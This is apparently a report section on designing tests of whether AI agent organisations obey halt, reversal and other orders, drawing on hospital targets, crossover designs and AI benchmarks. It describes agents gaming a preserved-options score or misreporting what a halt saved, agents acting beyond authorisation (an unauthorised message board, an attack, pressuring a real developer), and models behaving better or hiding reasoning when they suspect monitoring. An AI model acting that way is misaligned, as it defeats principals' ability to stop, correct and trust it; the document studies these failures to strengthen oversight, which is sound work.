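### England's four-hour target

The best evidence on the effects of speed targets comes from English hospitals. From 2004, emergency departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later cut the target to 95%. Managers whose hospitals did badly risked losing their jobs, according to the NBER paper *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*.

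Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the wider system of health targets at the time a combination of targets and "terror". They argue that it relied on the doubtful assumptions that the measured part of a service could stand for the whole and that gaming didn't matter. According to a University of Oxford summary, they found that staff and managers made sure they hit targets even if the overall quality of care fell. The four-hour target encourages this, because a doctor can meet it by admitting a patient who could have gone home after another hour of tests.

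Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that doctors admitted more patients under the target and treated them more intensively. But affected patients also spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department, and mortality fell by 14%. In their 2018 working paper, they conclude that the shorter waits probably saved the lives, rather than the extra admissions, because mortality fell most among the groups of patients whose waits fell most. They acknowledge on VoxEU that this comparison between groups doesn't prove cause.

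Both accounts can be right. The target distorted medical decisions but, on this evidence, did more good than harm, because waiting was dangerous and hospitals had been doing too little about it. For the same reason, a speed target for halts should work well when an organisation does serious harm every minute it keeps running, and badly when most of the harm comes from what the halt destroys. The economists could also check the target against deaths, which a hospital can't easily disguise. The nearest equivalent for a halt is what it actually takes to reverse the halt later, which principals learn only if they order a reversal.

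### How to game the options score

An organisation that knows its score includes preserved options can use them as an excuse for delay. If speed and options have equal weight and the target is one minute, halting in two minutes instead of one lowers the speed score from 1 to 0.5. But if the organisation can claim that the extra minute raised its options score from 0.2 to 0.8, its overall score rises from 0.6 to 0.65.

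After a long delay, the organisation has hardly any reason to hurry. Its speed score is 0.1 after ten minutes and about 0.02 after an hour, so waiting another 50 minutes lowers its total score by only 0.04. In that time, the faulty agent that makes 50 purchases a second would make 150,000 more. Principals can prevent this by setting a firm time limit or by penalising the organisation for the harm it does while it delays.

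The ratio also rewards organisations whose work was hard to reverse from the start. Suppose a tidy firm could have reversed its work for $1,000 before a halt but needs $4,000 afterwards, giving it a preserved share of 0.25. An untidy firm whose costs rise from $8,000 to $10,000 scores 0.8, although its work is more expensive to reverse both before and after. An agent could deliberately raise its score in the same way, by making cancellation difficult before any order arrives. Comparing the dollar costs exposes this. Principals should record the "before" costs themselves in advance, just as Chen requires the contract to fix the safe default so that nobody can choose a convenient one later.

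The easiest way for agents to inflate the score is to overstate what the halt saved, for example by reporting that every purchase is still cancellable when half of them aren't. Honest descriptions can also mislead. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft register with the safety hints that come with 481 software tools. The two differed on 118 tools, and 33 of those looked easier to undo in the hints than in the register. Neither list is certain to be right, so a score based on either could be wrong.

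A successful demonstration can overstate what was saved if it erases other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a table that an agent had created, the database matched its starting state exactly, but a row that someone else had added in the meantime was lost.

Principals can discourage exaggeration by recalculating the score whenever they order a reversal. If an organisation said that reversal would cost $10,000 and it costs $40,000, its preserved share falls to a quarter of what it claimed. But this does little to deter an organisation that expects no reversal, so principals also need to order some reversals without warning, as tests.

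## How can a series of test orders reveal that one order blocks another?

A surprise reversal can reveal that one order blocks another only if it comes after the organisation has obeyed a different order. Suppose the wholesaler's principals test four kinds of order separately, and the firm passes every test. It halts within seconds by giving up its supplier logins, keeps to a limit of 50 purchases a day, switches from furniture to heaters overnight, and cancels a day's 200 purchases in a minute. Then the principals halt the firm one afternoon and order the cancellation the next morning. Without the logins, a clerk has to phone the suppliers and cancels only 80 of the 200 purchases. The separate tests missed this because the principals restored the logins before each one.

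### Four versions of the same test

To find out whether a halt blocks a reversal, principals have to test four versions of the same situation. In this example, the halt comes at five on Wednesday, and the order to cancel Wednesday's 200 purchases comes at one on Thursday, by which time half the cancellation windows have closed.

| Version | What the principals do | Purchases cancelled |
|---|---|---|
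| Reversal alone | Order the cancellation at five on Wednesday | 200 |
| Wait | Give no halt order, and order the cancellation at one on Thursday | 100 |
| Fast halt | Halt the firm within seconds, then order the cancellation at one on Thursday | 40 |
| Slow halt | Allow an hour for the halt, then order the cancellation at one on Thursday | 80 |

In the slow version, the wholesaler uses the hour to swap its logins for ones that only allow cancelling. On Thursday, 100 purchases are still open, and the suppliers of 60 of them don't offer such logins. The agent cancels the other 40 online, and the clerk cancels 40 of the 60 by phone.

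Comparing the versions shows what caused the lost cancellations. As before, waiting accounts for 100 of them and the fast halt for another 60. The wholesaler could have avoided 40 of those 60 by halting more slowly, so the halt order itself caused at most 20. It may have caused fewer, since a third way of halting might have avoided those losses too.

The comparison works only if the reversal covers the same 200 purchases in every version and comes at the same time on Thursday. If the principals timed the reversal order from the end of the halt, the slow version would get it an hour later and lose another 25 purchases. They should also check how the organisation used its extra hour. If it did nothing for 59 minutes and then gave up every login, the slow version would look as bad as the fast one, and the principals would wrongly blame the order.

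### A foreclosure index

Let *C* be the share of order *B* that the organisation carries out within a fixed deadline and budget. The foreclosure index for obeying *A* before *B* is

*F* = 1 − *C*(*B* after *A*) ÷ *C*(*B* after an equal wait)

For the fast halt, the index is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. For the slow halt, it is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so haste accounts for the other 0.4 of the fast halt's 0.6. An index of 0 means that *A* did no harm to *B*, and 1 means that *A* made *B* impossible within the limits. The index is negative if *A* helped *B*, as a halt might by stopping the purchasing agents from spending the refund money on Thursday morning.

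Dividing by the result for the reversal alone would give 0.8, which attributes to the halt the effect of time that would have passed anyway. The wait version supplies the baseline that principals can't observe in a single firm. If the waiting firm can't carry out any of *B*, the index is undefined, and the principals should repeat the test with a shorter wait. If the organisation completes *B* in both versions but at different costs, they should compare the costs.

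AI agents don't behave the same way every time, so one run of each version isn't enough. The 200 purchases in a run don't count as 200 trials either, because a single lost login can affect all of them. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the principals want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ, a standard formula gives the number of runs they need of each version:

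*n* ≈ 16σ²/δ²

If σ and δ are equal, that means 16 runs of each. Principals should look at the worst runs as well as the average, because an average index of 0.1 could mean a slight loss in every run or complete foreclosure in one run in ten.

### Twelve pairs in four series

Testing all twelve pairs this way takes 32 versions: four with one order alone, four with one order after a wait, twelve with the first order of a pair obeyed quickly, and twelve with it obeyed slowly. At 16 runs each, that is 512 runs. Giving all four orders in a row, in sequences chosen so that each pair comes up, takes fewer runs.

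Williams (1949) devised a way to do this for experiments that apply several treatments in succession to the same material. Williams, in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed that *n* sequences are enough when the number of treatments *n* is even, and that an odd number needs 2*n*. Four orders therefore need four series, but adding a fifth, such as "resume", would raise that to ten. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page from a statistics course, gives a suitable square for four treatments. With orders in place of its letters, it reads:

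| Series | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halt | Throttle | Redirect | Reverse |
| 2 | Throttle | Reverse | Halt | Redirect |
| 3 | Redirect | Halt | Reverse | Throttle |
| 4 | Reverse | Redirect | Throttle | Halt |

Each order appears once in every row and column, and each of the twelve pairs appears once as neighbours, counting halt then reverse (series 3) and reverse then halt (series 2) as different pairs. A more obvious square, which moves the first order to the end each time, would also have each order once in every row and column, but it would contain only four different pairs of neighbours, each three times, and would never test a reversal straight after a halt.

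Statisticians call the lasting effect of an earlier treatment carry-over. Researchers running a drug trial try to avoid it with a washout period, which gives the first drug time to leave the body before they give the second. A test for foreclosure is meant to measure carry-over, so the principals must not repair anything between orders. Even a washout period might not remove it, because a wholesaler that has lost its logins doesn't get them back by waiting, and more of its cancellation windows close in the meantime.

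Between series, however, the principals should reset everything, including the simulated suppliers and the agents' memories. Otherwise a login lost in series 1 would spoil series 2, and agents that remembered the last series could prepare for the next. The principals should also state in each order how much of the previous one it lifts. If they tell a halted firm to cancel purchases without saying that it may act again, they are testing whether it guesses correctly what they meant.

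Designers of crossover trials usually consider only the lingering effects of the immediately preceding treatment. According to Penn State, they assume that the effects of earlier treatments are negligible, partly because allowing for them makes the design impractical. That assumption is risky for test orders, because if a log is deleted during a halt, nobody might notice until a reversal three orders later. If the reversal at the end of series 1 fails, any of the three earlier orders could be the cause.

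The square is therefore best for finding suspicious pairs, which the principals can then test separately in all four versions. Repeating the square also helps, especially if they assign the orders to different places each time. In a second square, redirect and reverse could come first in a series, so no earlier order could confuse the result. Repeating the last order of each series adds the four cases in which an order follows itself. For example, reversing Wednesday's purchases and then Tuesday's would show whether the first reversal had used up the money for cancellation fees.

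### Faults that need three orders

Some faults appear only after two earlier orders. Suppose the wholesaler has $10,000 in reserve. A throttle order leads it to sign one large contract with a $6,000 exit fee, which it can afford. An order to redirect to heaters uses up $6,000 of the reserve, which still leaves enough to cancel ordinary purchases for $2,000. After both orders, it has only $4,000 left and can't pay the $6,000 exit fee. Testing cancellation after just one of these orders would not reveal the problem.

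Software testers have a method for such cases. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, define a sequence covering array as a set of tests in which every selection of *t* events occurs in every possible order. Other events may come in between. For pairs, two tests are always enough, because listing the events once forwards and once backwards puts each event both before and after every other. For three of four events, six tests cover all 24 possible orders:

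1. Halt, reverse, throttle, redirect
2. Throttle, halt, redirect, reverse
3. Throttle, reverse, redirect, halt
4. Redirect, halt, throttle, reverse
5. Redirect, reverse, throttle, halt
6. Reverse, halt, redirect, throttle

The second series would catch the unaffordable contract, provided the halt in the middle didn't stop the wholesaler from signing it. The Williams square covers only 16 of the 24 three-way orders. The six series also include all twelve pairs as neighbours at least once, so principals who can run two more series should probably use these to look for faults. The square is still better for comparing pairs, because it tests each pair equally often.

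The saving grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible sequences, but Kuhn and colleagues found 14 tests that cover every order of any three events. Their program generates many random sequences, keeps the one that covers the most new orders, adds its reverse, and repeats this until every order is covered.

They tried the method on a system of a laptop and several other devices, where the order of connecting them mattered. About 7,000 sequences were valid, far too many to test by hand. They started from a set of 12 tests, adjusted it to remove impossible sequences, and found several faults that no pair of events could explain, so testing pairs alone would have missed them.

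That system is very different from a firm, though. Connecting a cable either works or doesn't, but an agent may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday, so principals would have to run each series several times. A failed series also doesn't show which of the earlier orders caused the failure. An order's settings can matter too, since a limit of 50 purchases a day may interfere with later orders more than a limit of 100. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* describes a 2022 extension of the method that covers combinations of input values in order.

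### What InterruptBench measured

The most detailed published test of changing orders is InterruptBench, a set of 165 interrupted web tasks that Zou and colleagues released in April 2026. They tested six models on it: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, a Qwen3 model, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 3.

Success levelled off after about ten actions, whether the user's message was an addition, a revision or a retraction. With additions, Sonnet's success rate was about 40% by the tenth action and 44% by the thirtieth, while Haiku's was 33% and then 38%. By the thirtieth action, DeepSeek had reached about 30% and Qwen3 about 26%.

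The control runs, in which the agent never received the message, show how much the message mattered. For additions, Opus reached the final goal in 55% of tasks with the message and 13% without it. The figures were 54% and 2% for revisions, and 52% and 30% for retractions. The smaller gap for retractions makes sense because an agent that meets an unnecessary condition may still give the right answer.

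The researchers also gave agents up to three interruptions of mixed kinds:

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 19% | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3 | 4% | 12% | 19% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

Each message contained information the agent needed, so an agent that received only one of them was often trying to solve a task with missing or false details. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that obeying one instruction makes the next easier to obey. Zou and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek did slightly worse at three interruptions because later messages interfered with earlier ones, but the difference was one task out of 165.

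They also varied when the interruption came. Opus did better with late interruptions, succeeding in 57% of tasks when the message came four-fifths of the way through and 47% when it came one-fifth of the way through. They report that smaller models did worse with late interruptions, which would be a sign that unfinished work gets in the way. But the published results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four positions are identical to the last decimal on every website. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of those models' results can't be relied on.

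InterruptBench can't detect foreclosure, because its interruptions never invalidate the progress an agent has already made. When an agent fails, it could still have achieved the new goal. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland. The agent that failed left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong trip. Its earlier work caused the mistake, but it could have corrected the form at any time.

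To test whether obeying one order blocks obeying another, the benchmark would need actions that expire or can't be undone, such as a purchase in its online shop that the agent can cancel only within the next five steps. It would also need comparison runs in which the same number of steps passed without the earlier order.

### Newer tests of successive instructions

Several papers from later in 2026 come closer in some respects. *IHBench* (2026) tests how voice agents handle a caller's interruption during a set procedure, such as an insurance claim. If the caller says the address was for work, not home, the agent has to take in the correction, avoid repeating what the caller has already heard, and resume at the right step. This tests whether the agent can keep its place, not whether one order blocks another, since the agent can always say another sentence.

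In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied agents that prepare a request with approval but lose the approval before they carry it out. Five models knew that they needed a current approval. When they received timely notice of the withdrawal, three of them avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and the other two avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly finished the job, even when they could have looked up the change. Principals who test a halt should therefore include runs in which the order reaches only some of the agents. A purchasing agent that doesn't know about the halt may keep buying while another agent is cancelling.

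*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes software that records which steps depend on which instructions, to limit what a changed instruction disturbs. If a user changes the plans of one of two passengers, the software withdraws approval for that passenger's flight and leaves the other's in place. A record like this could help principals predict which pairs of orders will conflict, but it only tracks permission to act, and a step may already have had its effect by the time the software withdraws permission.

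None of these tests compares the same second order with and without the first. StreamBench, the set of office tasks that gave agents up to five instructions in a row, didn't vary the sequence.

### Stand-down drills

Proposals for testing whole groups of agents have focused on stopping them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. It also calls for testing agents as a team. Tests of single agents can miss what agents do together. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

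Tsipursky gives a more detailed procedure in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee asks an agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a vendor notice and an account update that wait in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Somebody then checks independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, the credentials no longer work, and the logs recorded all of this.

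Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* adds that an order to stop can have a deadline. In its hypothetical example, a military logistics system's screen confirms that it has stopped, but a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments until it is too late to cancel them safely. The article therefore recommends that the offices running defence programmes measure how long it takes to withdraw authority from every part of the system, and warns against averages that hide occasional dangerous delays. It also recommends practising essential work without the AI and retesting after any new model, tool or permission.

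According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies' voluntary guidance recommends drills and outside auditors. None of these recommendations includes drill results.

A wholesaler that gave up its logins would pass all of these drills with full marks. Tsipursky even makes this a condition of passing by checking that the credentials no longer work. Adding a second order would fix this with little extra work. When the employee withdraws permission halfway through, the agent has already made about half of the changes, so the employee can then order them undone. If the organisation can't undo them, complying with the first order has foreclosed compliance with the second, which a test of stopping alone would have scored as a success.

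### Testing on a copy or on the real firm

A simulated copy suits the full set of tests because the principals can reset it to exactly the same Wednesday hundreds of times. A test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which agents broke into the simulated network of a fictional company, gives a rough idea of the price. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 512 runs would cost about $86,000, and 16 runs of each series in the Williams square about $10,750. The comparison is loose because each AISI run simulated a break-in, while these tests would simulate a firm of agents doing business for several days.

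The same test shows how a copy can differ from a real company without anyone intending it. The network had no real users, old systems or security staff. AISI switched off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on simulated machines, and a wrongly configured router gave the agents a better starting position than planned. A copy of the wholesaler could easily have a similar flaw, such as a test login that never expires. The halt would then appear to preserve access that the real firm would lose.

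Testing the real firm avoids these errors, but nobody can reset it to its state on Wednesday and rerun the test, so the principals would have to compare similar days. Each Wednesday they could choose at random whether to halt one product line, and each Thursday they could order the firm to cancel ten purchases it had made for that line. Collecting 16 weeks with a halt and 16 without would take about eight months, and the firm might change its AI model twice in that time. Live tests are too slow to cover twelve pairs of orders, but a few can show whether the copy's results are believable.

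Testing with only a few purchases limits the firm's losses if one order does block another. If eight of the ten purchases stand and the furniture loses half its value, the firm loses $4,000. If it had made all 200 purchases and the same share stood, it would lose $80,000.

The test can also burden suppliers, who may start packing goods that the wholesaler never wanted. The principals could ask a few suppliers for permission in advance and pay them for their trouble. But a supplier who knows about the test may be more lenient than usual, so the agreement should specify that the normal cancellation terms apply.

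Even a test meant to involve no outsiders can reach them. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at simulated break-ins with internet access on. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent mistook two unconnected software developers for part of the exercise. It created fake accounts and pressed one developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused. TechRadar reports that about half of the incidents AI companies have disclosed from training and testing involved an outside party, and that Anthropic told some models they were in an offline simulation when their machines were connected to the internet.

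If the wholesaler's copy has a working mailbox, an agent told to reverse a simulated week could cancel the firm's real purchases. Before the first run, somebody should therefore block every connection from the copy except those to the simulated suppliers, then try to send a message out to check that the block works.

### When the agents suspect a test

An agent that recognises a test can keep its logins during the test and give them up in a real halt. AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to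 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Suppose an agent preserves every option when it suspects a test, for an index of 0, and otherwise halts in the way that gives an index of 0.6. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the average index will be 0.04 × 0.6, or about 0.02, and the principals will think the halt is harmless. In about half of all sets of 16 runs, no run would reveal the problem.

That is close to the worst case, because an agent can wonder whether it is in a test and still behave as usual. Anthropic's figures suggest that awareness sometimes affects behaviour. Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company doesn't report how much the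 model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

Suspicion could also distort the comparison between versions. A halt followed by a reversal the next day looks more like a test than an ordinary Thursday does. If agents behave better when they are suspicious, they will do better after the halt than after the wait, and the index will come out too low. The principals can reduce this bias by giving the waiting firm a harmless order at five on Wednesday, such as a request for a stock report.

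More realistic copies should help too. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic is working on realism but admits that its measures of awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Reading an agent's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best of the earlier models tested, the figure was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that agents wrote down less of their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

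Small live tests give the agent no simulation to detect, because the principals actually halt a product line and cancel ten purchases. The agent may still guess that the order is a drill, but treating it differently from a genuine order would be risky, because both come through the same channel and have real consequences. An agent could still behave well when only $10,000 is at stake but protect a larger contract, so principals should occasionally include a purchase big enough to matter.
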